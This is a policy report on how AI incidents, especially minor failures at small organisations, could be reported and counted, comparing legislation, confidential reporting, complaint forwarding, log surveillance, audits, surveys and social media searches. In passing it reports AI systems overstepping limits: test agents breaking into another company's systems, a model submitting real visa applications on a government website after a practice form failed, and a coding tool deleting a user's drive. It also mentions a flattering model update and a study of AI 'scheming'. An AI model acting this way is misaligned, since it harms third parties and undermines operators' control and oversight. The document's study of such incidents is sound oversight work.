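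California's mandatory reporting threshold has already excluded an event far more serious than a wrong booking. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research institute. GovAI recommends that these laws also cover near misses. That change would cover more events at the largest developers, but not at the clinic.

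### Federal bills and the measures of October 2026

H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, is the bill that comes closest to covering the clinic. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, with a national database. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* includes "failures" among these flaws, alongside security vulnerabilities, so a wrong booking could qualify, depending on the definitions. Under the amended text (House Science Committee, 2026), NIST would first convene industry, researchers, non-profits and government departments to agree on those definitions, but a four-person clinic is unlikely to send anybody.

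Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER bill, would impose duties based on the computing power used in training. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a company would have to report incidents from the day it crossed the threshold, even if it had no revenue. This would close a gap for rich start-ups that have not yet sold anything, but it would not cover a small firm that builds a product on somebody else's model.

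In October 2026 the White House began to demand reports without waiting for Congress. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that preceded this demand. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.

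NIST and two security agencies also published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The clinic's error still does not qualify, because the booking assistant was in ordinary use and followed its settings.

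The practices also cover near misses. Under them, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct the agent's actions and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. This is reasonable to expect of a company that trains frontier models, but probably not of the clinic, where a receptionist keeps records in a diary.

A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists describes a much broader scheme, a national hub for AI incident reports that would start with the OECD's definitions. The hub could therefore accept the clinic's lost fees as an AI incident.

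### Whether to start broad or narrow

J. Nathan Matias and Baobao Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University argue for a wider reporting duty in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their October 2026 memo responding to the RAISE Act. They say the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the risk of an AI agent. They would consider how independently it acts, where it is used and what tools it can operate.

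They also argue that reporting should span the whole "deployment supply chain". When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model on their own machines, where the company cannot observe what goes wrong. If the booking assistant used such a model, only the firm selling the assistant and the clinics using it could see its errors. A law that required reports only from the model's developer would place the duty on a company with no information about those errors.

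This argument seems right, but it concerns who must report, not how serious an event must be before it is reported. A legislature could extend RAISE to every firm in the chain and keep the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Small firms would then have a new legal duty but almost nothing to report. Matias and Zhang are largely concerned with preventing catastrophes. One of their examples is a computer worm, built by University of Toronto researchers, that used publicly available AI models to adapt as it spread.

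Their recommendation to reduce the burden of reporting matters more for minor failures. They note that RAISE gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and call for shared infrastructure, common standards and rules on conflicts of interest.

Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, advises governments to start with security incidents alone. Security specialists have spent decades developing ways to report software vulnerabilities, and most people accept that sharing this information serves both companies and the public. Reports of harm are more contentious because they can increase powerful companies' legal liability. McGregor points out that even the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for the authority to publish data on product hazards, and that software has never faced comparable scrutiny. Governments could add other kinds of incident once they had the staff and experience.

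If a government followed this advice, it would require a report of an attack that tricked the booking assistant into revealing patients' names, but not of the assistant giving wrong times for a month. The later expansion might never happen. The system's forms would also be designed for security incidents, and its staff would be trained for them, yet McGregor himself warns that security methods fit other AI incidents badly. He suggests that governments label such data as security incidents, which would at least stop people from mistaking it for a record of all AI failures.

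Another objection to a broad duty is that it would burden small firms. In its July amendment, the European Union notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and it relaxes a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because of the burden on smaller businesses. Lawmakers who have just relaxed that duty are unlikely to require the same firms to report every wrong price.

The ten thousand shops would have good reason not to report their shared error. They already lose 10,000 hours a month to it, and compulsory half-hour reports would take another 5,000. Two-minute reports would take about 330 hours, but most would still be unnecessary, because analysts can detect a shared fault from a small, steady fraction of the errors. A narrow legal duty to report serious events, combined with a quick voluntary route for minor ones, therefore suits small deployments better than a general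 duty to report.

### Confidential reports to a neutral body

The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report safety problems confidentially. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, funds it.

The scheme was a response to a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA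 took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone.

A pilot fills in a form. NASA's analysts read it and may phone the pilot with questions. They remove names and other identifying details, and return a slip that proves the pilot filed a report. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it. Many of the anonymous reports go into a public database.

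The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, but the scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of in another way. It will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

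NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Most come from airline crews, but private pilots also use it. Private pilots are the closest parallel to small deployers, since a person who flies a small plane at weekends has no safety department. The form is short, and a pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace has a strong personal reason to fill it in.

A similar scheme for AI would mainly change the disclosure and capture filters, because people could report failures without publicity and without having to interest a journalist. In the earlier worked example, which used invented probabilities, a failure in a small deployment had a 0.00018 chance of becoming a database entry. If small organisations still disclosed only a tenth of their recorded failures, but to a body that accepted every report, the chance would rise twentyfold to 0.0036, or about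 one in 280.

A ten-person firm would spend perhaps half an hour on each report and would need no new software or lawyer. The neutral body would bear most of the expense, because it would have to employ people who understand both AI and the reporter's trade. NASA's analysts can assume that pilots know basic aviation terms, whereas an AI scheme would receive reports from florists, dentists and accountants about hundreds of products.

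The waiver probably biases the reports towards events that somebody else may have noticed. A pilot who suspects a controller saw the mistake on radar has more to gain from filing than one who is sure nobody did. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

The clinic would gain little from such a waiver, since no regulator is likely to fine it for telling patients the wrong time. A waiver could work better for accountants and lawyers, whose professional bodies can discipline them. If an accountant's AI tool put a wrong figure in a client's tax return, the professional body could offer leniency in exchange for a prompt report. The client could still sue, and a very small practice may fear that more than discipline.

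ASRS's long record is good evidence that people will admit to mistakes if they trust the recipient. McGregor credits aviation's blameless culture, in which people report because they know the purpose is to prevent a repeat. It is harder to say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Confidentiality also makes under-reporting harder to measure, because once the staff have removed a clinic's name, researchers cannot match the report to the clinic's own records.

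### Developers that log and forward complaints

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected reactions from manufacturers as well as from doctors who know how to contact a regulator. If a patient telephones a drug's manufacturer to complain of a rash, the company must record and assess the complaint. In the EU, it must forward serious suspected reactions within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90. In the United States, the FDA receives most of its drug reports through manufacturers.

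The same arrangement for AI would start with an email that the clinic might send anyway, in which the receptionist tells the booking assistant's developer that patients are coming at the wrong time. The developer would add the release number, the name of the language model and the settings, remove the patients' names and forward the report to a common pool. If the problem seemed to come from the language model, the developer would also inform the company that trained it.

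This would ease disclosure, because people complain to a supplier more readily than they publicise their own mistakes. It would also largely remove the capture filter. Suppose small organisations told the developer about 30% of the failures they recorded, and the developer forwarded 90% of these complaints. With the other invented probabilities unchanged, the chance of an error becoming an entry would rise to about 0.0097, or one in 103. A thousand clinics with 600 errors a month between them would record 36 and send the developer about 11 complaints. The developer would forward about ten, of which about six would pass the scope filter and become entries, compared with about one entry every nine months under the original figures.

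A ten-person deployer would face almost no cost, but a ten-person developer would have more to do. Its thousand clinics would send it 11 complaints a month, which would take a little under four hours to handle at 20 minutes each. The set-up would probably cost more, since the firm would need a standard form, a secure way to send data and somebody who knew the rules. A developer with one large product could spread this cost over many customers, but a two-person start-up with 20 customers could not. A law could exempt the smallest developers, but their customers' errors would then be missing from the pool. US device law has a similar exemption for doctors' offices.

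Existing AI law contains only part of this arrangement. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect information about how their products perform after sale, and an amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Developers do not have to forward complaints about minor errors, and the requirement to collect information does not cover the booking assistant because it is not a high-risk system.

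A duty to log and forward complaints would leave each developer in charge of the evidence against its own product. It could label a clinic's problem a customer's mistake, answer complaints by telephone and keep no notes, or make its support address hard to find. A conscientious developer that forwarded every complaint would appear to sell the worst product. This may be true of the two manufacturers that account for most of the FDA's reports on AI devices. Developers would also resist the duty unless the law limited the use of complaint logs in court, because the logs would be useful to a customer's lawyer.

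Having customers complain to the regulator first avoids some of these problems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes each complaint it receives to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. The regulator therefore has its own copy before the company can reclassify anything. But customers must know that the regulator exists, and a shopkeeper with a faulty chatbot is more likely to know the seller.

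The CFPB's experience also shows that collecting complaints does not ensure that anyone will analyse them together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the system concentrates on resolving each complaint, and they know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from looking at the complaints together. Researchers who did analyse them together found troubling trends. An AI scheme could easily have the same problem, replying to each clinic and correcting its setting without investigating why so many clinics had the same wrong one.

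### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a design whose main purpose is to find patterns. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report an experience that seemed wrong. An administrator decides in advance what kind of pattern will lead to action and combines the reports over time. Each scheme would cover one system, such as a single booking product, whereas the AIID collects separate events about any AI system.

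The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency. The developer can consult its logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outsider doesn't have the logs or control the product, but it can pressure the developer through publicity or the courts.

One hospital system collected comments on an AI scribe from doctors, who described its mistakes in their own words. The researchers also had the scribe's text and the doctors' corrections. A program grouped similar comments, and the preliminary results showed types of error that could endanger patients. A hospital can use such results to warn its staff and give the developer specific feedback. One doctor might dismiss a wrong dose in a note as a slip, but thirty similar comments would suggest that the scribe handles doses badly.

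A report button would help most with attribution, because people could report a problem without being certain that AI caused it. If the button also saved the conversation, it would help keep a record of what happened. A public reporting channel would not depend on news coverage, and its administrator could accept errors too small for the AI Incident Database (AIID).

A member of staff might take a minute to report an error, but the clinic could not run its own scheme. With an error every seven weeks, it would wait years to see a pattern, so somebody would have to combine reports from many clinics. A physiotherapists' association could do this for its members, who already know it and pay it a subscription, though it would probably have to hire an analyst.

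An administrator who keeps checking for patterns will eventually find one by chance. Suppose a sound product receives an average of two reports of wrong dates a month, and the administrator investigates whenever there are six or more. If the reports are independent, this happens in about 1.7% of months. Over five years of monthly checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 63%. With a hundred such products, the administrator would investigate an average of one or two a month for no reason.

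Dai and several co-authors developed a method for this problem in an earlier paper about unfair treatment. It tests continuously whether one group, such as Black applicants for a bank's loans, reports harm more often than expected, and it keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the test runs. The method depends on groups not differing too much in their willingness to report. A group that complained three times as readily as another could appear to suffer more harm when it did not.

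The main source of bias in any such scheme is that some people are more willing to report than others. People who dislike AI may report every slip, rivals could organise false complaints, and busy staff may report nothing. In the hospital project, doctors differed in how they gave feedback, and the analysis did not yet correct for this. Some people will never learn that the button exists. A patient who receives a wrong time by text message may not know that an AI system sent it.

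The evidence that aggregation works comes mostly from outside AI. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analysed reports from the US vaccine reporting system and found that the added risk appeared to be limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex earlier would have revealed this.

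Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 to report videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything. FairFare, a project that collects rideshare drivers' pay records, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

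OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the nearest AI example. Users posted complaints on Twitter, where likes and reposts gave a crude count of them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. But the flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, and no comparable response followed. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit's emphasis on individual stories may have been one reason, though they acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix. Complaints about a booking assistant that gets appointment times wrong by an hour would attract even less attention on social media.

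Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so nobody can yet say how many small firms would take part. A scheme may struggle to get funding as well as reports. Outside audits often depend on grants, and some disappear when the funding ends. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked Uber drivers' pay, no longer exists. An association with subscription income would be more secure, but whether it used a form, a complaint line or a button, it could collect only the errors that someone noticed. In the worked example, small deployments fail to detect 60% of their errors.

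## Finding failures without waiting for reports

Every reporting scheme depends on somebody noticing an error and passing it on. In active surveillance, investigators search for the events themselves instead of waiting for reports. A 2007 law required the FDA to monitor medicines this way, and the agency created a national network called the Sentinel System.

### How Sentinel counts harm from medicines

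Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims, the records of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that US insurers keep to pay bills. If a patient goes to hospital with internal bleeding, the bill records the diagnosis whether or not a doctor suspects a drug caused it. By April 2024 the network covered 128.7 million people with current insurance, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

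The data stay with the insurers and healthcare organisations, called "data partners", which convert their records to a common format. When the FDA has a question, the operations centre sends every partner the same program. The partners run it on their own computers and return summary counts, which the centre adds up. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, patients' names never leave the partner, and the centre doesn't usually tell the FDA which partner supplied which result.

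The FDA used a pilot version of the network to investigate dabigatran, a blood thinner it had approved in October 2010. As NEJM Clinician recounts, the agency received an unexpected number of reports of bleeding, and the press questioned the drug's safety. But all blood thinners can cause bleeding, and doctors may be more likely to report it when the drug is new. To find out whether dabigatran caused bleeding more often than warfarin, a much older drug, the FDA needed to know how many people took each one and for how long.

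Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* gives the counts of gastrointestinal bleeding up to the end of 2011 among patients who had taken neither drug in the previous 183 days.

| Drug | New users | Days at risk | Patients with a bleed | Bleeds per 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran | 12,195 | 1,177,701 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Warfarin | 119,940 | 10,832,267 | 338 | 3.1 |

The bleeding rate on dabigatran was about half the rate on warfarin, and in November 2012 the FDA concluded that bleeding did not appear to be more common with the new drug.

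A larger study then partly reversed this conclusion. FDA (2014) compared more than 134,000 Medicare patients aged 65 or over and adjusted for differences between the two groups more thoroughly than the pilot query had allowed. Gastrointestinal bleeding was 28% more common on dabigatran, although bleeding in the brain was much rarer. In the pilot's wider group of new dabigatran users, the bleeding rate rose with age, from 0.9 per 100,000 days among people aged 41 to 54 to 3.4 among those aged 75 to 84. The FDA thought the patients' ages might explain the contradiction, but it was still investigating.

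A denominator alone therefore does not make a comparison fair when two products have different kinds of users.

Even so, FDA now uses Sentinel routinely. Minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) list 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and one withdrawal. Many analyses lead to no action. When Sentinel cannot answer a question, the usual causes are gaps in methods and in the claims data, which contain little clinical detail.

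### Developers' usage logs

No network like Sentinel appears to exist for AI. The closest equivalent to insurance claims would be the logs that developers keep of how customers use their products. Firms that sell booking assistants could agree to run the same query every week, counting the bookings each assistant made and how many of those bookings staff changed soon after the patient arrived. Like the triggers in hospital records, these changes would be clues to possible failures.

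A thousand clinics with 300 bookings a month each would have 300,000 bookings a month between them. If an update to the language model raised the share of changed bookings from 2 to 5 per 1,000, the number of changed bookings across all the clinics would rise from 600 to 1,500 a month, which would be hard for an analyst to miss. At an average clinic, the number would rise from 0.6 to 1.5 a month, and staff would probably dismiss the increase.

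Logs could also reveal a fault in a shared model, which the proportional reporting ratio can miss. The number of changes per 1,000 bookings would rise in every product that used the model.

A few companies' logs could cover a large part of the market. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, although they do not give the figure for small organisations. But a company that supplies a model might see only the text that passes through its system. The firm that sells the booking assistant is more likely to know which clinic made a booking and whether it was later changed or cancelled.

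Some failures leave nothing unusual in either company's logs. The physiotherapy clinic's assistant followed a wrong setting for a month, so its conversations with patients would have looked normal. The evidence was in the clinic's diary, where the receptionist corrected the times, and the developer could see it only if the diary was connected to the assistant. A shop's chatbot can quote £40 for a £50 item in an ordinary conversation, and an analyst would need the shop's price list to recognise the mistake.

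In other cases the right answer is a matter of judgement. Ezell and colleagues mention requests that are open to interpretation, such as one for a "concise summary". If a user asks for a summary and then leaves, the log does not show whether the summary was good enough to use.

Logs also contain little about consequences. A log might show that a patient was given the wrong appointment time, but not that the patient lost wages by coming back another day. If an organisation runs a model on its own computers, the developer has no log.

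The biggest difference from Sentinel is who holds the data. An insurer did not make dabigatran and loses little if the drug turns out to be dangerous. An AI developer would be counting its own product's failures, and could define failure narrowly or leave out an embarrassing release. OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide show that logs can produce valuable numbers, but OpenAI decided what to measure and when to publish the results.

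Sentinel's checks would make manipulation harder. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, a program tests each partner's data for missing values and inconsistencies, and staff then compare the data with the partner's previous update. A sudden fall in a developer's count of changed bookings would prompt questions. But Sentinel withholds its partners' names, which would not suit AI, because a regulator would need to know which developer supplied a high count to tell whose product was at fault.

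Companies whose products connect to the AI product might be better data partners. A firm that sells calendar software could count how often clinics move appointments that an AI assistant made, though it would need a way to tell the assistant's bookings from the receptionist's. It would have no reason to hide the result unless it also sold the assistant.

Sending only counts would protect patients' privacy better than sending conversations, but counts from a small organisation could still identify someone. If a table reports one wrong appointment at a named clinic with four staff, neighbours might be able to guess who the patient was. Combining the counts from all of a product's customers before releasing them would largely solve this.

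### A panel of audited organisations

A public body could instead recruit a panel of small organisations and check a sample of their AI outputs. At the clinic, an auditor might visit every month, pick 50 bookings at random and compare each one with the conversation, the diary and the time the patient came. At a shop, the auditor would compare quoted prices with the price list. Unlike the developer, the auditor could find errors caused by a wrong setting. The panel could also include organisations that run models on their own computers.

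A panel is good at measuring common failures. If 60 of 300 clinics had at least one wrong booking in a year, the estimated share would be 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 25%. It is poor at detecting rare ones. Suppose the auditors look for cases in which an AI tool's error put someone in hospital, and find none among 300 firms in a year. If the true yearly rate per firm is *p*, the probability of this result is

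(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't say it is zero. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If no events occur among *n* firms, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

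| True yearly rate per firm | Firms affected, out of a million | Expected number in a panel of 300 | Chance that the panel includes at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 60 | Almost certain |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.03 | 3% |

The panel would probably miss a failure that put somebody in hospital at 1,000 firms a year, even though such a failure would be a scandal. To reduce the upper limit to 0.01%, the auditors would need about 30,000 firms. At two days of an auditor's time per firm each year and £400 a day, a panel of 300 would cost £240,000 a year and a panel of 30,000 would cost £24 million.

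The 1% limit also assumes that the auditors would find any event that happened. They would probably hear about a hospital admission, but a single wrong booking might not be in their sample. If they check a tenth of all bookings, they have a one-in-ten chance of finding an error that occurs once in the year, which raises the upper limit for such errors to about 10%.

Clinics are a safer unit to count than bookings, because bookings at one clinic share the same settings and tend to be right or wrong together. Fifty bookings a month at 300 clinics makes 180,000 a year, and if none were wrong, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the error rate of one in 60,000. But that calculation assumes the bookings are independent. Even clinics are not fully independent if they all use one product, and a year without errors is weak evidence of how that product will behave after its next update.

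Auditing can also change what it measures. An auditor who finds a dangerous error has to tell the clinic, which will correct it and perhaps check its bookings more carefully afterwards. After two years, the panel might make fewer errors than other small organisations. Replacing a third of the members every year would limit this effect but require more recruitment.

### Repeated surveys by size of firm

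Asking organisations what went wrong is cheaper than auditing them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office survey organisations about cyber security breaches. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* explains that random sampling reduces selection bias and that the survey includes the smallest firms, which make up the overwhelming majority of businesses.

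In the 2025/2026 survey, 43% of businesses, or about 612,000 nationwide, had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Most of these events were minor. When DSIT asked businesses about their most disruptive one, the median cost was £0, and three-quarters put it at £200 or less. The survey is good evidence that officials can count minor events at small firms, which would almost never make the news.

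Only 40% of the affected businesses told anyone outside the business about their most disruptive breach. DSIT does not break this figure down by size in its main findings, but the figure for small firms is probably similar because they greatly outnumber large ones. Of the businesses that did not report externally, 72% did not consider the breach significant enough, 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. Clinicians who fail to report drug reactions more often cite ignorance or lack of time, but a drug reaction is usually more serious than an unopened phishing email.

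Businesses that did tell someone mostly chose a company they already dealt with. Among those that told someone besides their IT supplier, 26% told their bank and 9% told Action Fraud, the national reporting centre. This means that at most about 4% of all affected businesses reported their worst breach to Action Fraud. Only 1% of those that reported told a trade or professional association. This suggests that a physiotherapists' association trying to collect AI errors could receive few reports, although it would presumably receive more if it asked its members for them.

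DSIT's survey already asks businesses about AI, but only about adoption and security. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of that group had practices to manage the security risks. No official survey appears to ask businesses of different sizes how often their AI tools make mistakes.

A survey could start by asking businesses whether an AI tool made a mistake last month that someone had to correct, how long the correction took, and whether they told anyone outside the business. If 500 respondents used AI and 150 of them had corrected a mistake, the share would be 30%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 34%. Answers to the third question would provide a direct measure of disclosure to replace the 10% guess in the earlier worked example.

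DSIT's 40% can't replace this guess, because a firm has good reason to call its bank after an attack on its account but no comparable reason to call anyone about a wrong appointment time.

Repeating the survey would show changes among small firms that a national total might hide. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of businesses that identified a breach fell from 50% to 43%. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributes the fall mainly to micro and small businesses, fewer of which identified phishing attacks. They may have received fewer phishing emails or recognised fewer of those they received.

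The same doubt affects comparisons between firms of different sizes. In the latest survey, 69% of large businesses identified a breach, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Large firms are probably more attractive targets, but they also have more people who look for attacks. A survey about AI errors would also miss every mistake that a receptionist did not notice or had forgotten by the time the interviewer called. Asking about the last month instead of the last year would help only with the forgotten mistakes.

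### Searching posts, reviews, complaints and claims

People also leave evidence of AI failures in places where nobody intended to collect it. Damien Charlotin was able to build a database from court decisions because judges had already described the errors in them. A small organisation's mistake is more likely to appear in a social media post, an app review, a complaint to a consumer agency, a list of software bugs or an insurance claim.

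Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X for signs of "scheming", a much more unusual kind of failure in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. Their program collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9.

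| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first model's screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

The search found about one incident for every 4,900 posts. According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of these incidents. In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs and client work.

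The number of false positives among the 698 is unclear. About three-quarters received the lowest passing score, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and the model scored 0.77 with their joint verdict.

This is a good result, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. Real incidents are rare in the full collection, so even a small error rate could produce a large share of false positives. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 370 of the 895 that passed would be false positives. To estimate how many of the 895 are real incidents, experts would need to check a random sample of them.

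The search also doesn't measure how much people used agents, so it can't give a failure rate. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the five months, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. More complaints about AI therefore don't fully explain the increase. But companies released several new AI agents during this period, so incidents may have risen because people used agents more.

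Anyone who adapted this method to low-grade failures would have to change two of its rules. The scoring instructions require the model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors and give them a low score. A wrong booking is a mundane error, so the search discards the failures that a study of small deployments would need to keep. The program also merges similar posts if they describe the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. This prevents one viral story from counting many times, but it could also count the same booking error at a hundred clinics as a single incident.

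The larger obstacle is that people who see failures in small deployments may not post about them. Many X users work in technology and know that a strange screenshot will interest their followers. The clinic's receptionist probably has no such audience, and her screenshot would contain a patient's name.

Other sources might reach different people:

- **App reviews** come from customers of a named product, including small businesses, and have a date. Few reviewers describe an error in enough detail to establish its cause.
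- **Software issue trackers**, the public lists where users report bugs, often include the version number and the steps that led to the error. They mostly attract programmers.
- **Complaints to consumer agencies** can come from a shop's customers, but a customer who paid the wrong price may not know that a chatbot was responsible. A search for "AI" would miss the complaint.

Insurers know how many policies they have sold and did not build the AI product, which makes them similar to Sentinel's data partners, but their claims records may not show when AI was involved. Trout and colleagues explain that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies for cyber attacks, professional mistakes and general liability, which may not mention AI. If an accountant's AI tool puts a wrong figure in a tax return, the insurer could record the claim as an ordinary professional error. Some insurers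 have begun to exclude AI from coverage, which would remove such claims from their records.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents with a standard classification. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices, helping to reduce deaths sharply. Trout has a commercial interest in the idea because he works for a company that underwrites AI insurance. The medical precedent is still relevant, but it concerns serious harm. The clinic would never claim for a few lost fees, which are probably less than the excess on its policy. Even for cyber attacks, only about half of the insured businesses in DSIT's survey said they would tell their insurer.

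### How the methods compare

| Method | Small organisations it reaches | Cost | Denominator | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' logs | Potentially thousands, except those that run models themselves | Low for customers, moderate for developers | Yes, such as bookings made | Weak, because developers count their own failures |
| Audited panel | A few hundred | High for each organisation | Yes, both firms and outputs | Strong, if the auditor chooses the sample |
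| Repeated survey | One or two thousand | Moderate, or low as part of an existing survey | Firms, but only a rough idea of use | Strong, but limited to errors that staff noticed |
| Search of posts, reviews and complaints | Those whose staff or customers write publicly | Low for each post, plus the cost of checking | No | Independent of developers, but sensitive to publicity |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders with losses large enough to claim | Moderate, because insurers must first label AI claims | Yes, policies | Fairly strong, although insurers may keep the data private |

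Developers' logs and an audited panel would be most useful together, because the panel could be used to estimate how many failures the logs miss. Suppose auditors found 200 wrong bookings at panel clinics that all used one assistant, and the developer's weekly query had flagged 50 of them, or 25%. If the query found 1,500 wrong bookings among all the developer's customers, after excluding changes that patients had requested, the true number would be about 6,000.

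This estimate would hold only if the panel resembled the other customers and the developer did not know which clinics were in it. A developer that knew could give those clinics' bookings special attention. The auditors would also have to repeat the comparison after major updates, since a new kind of error might be easier or harder to find in the logs.

Neither method would reliably reveal a serious failure that affects one firm in 10,000. The panel would almost certainly not include that firm, and the log might show only an ordinary conversation. Someone who knew about the harm would still have to report it.
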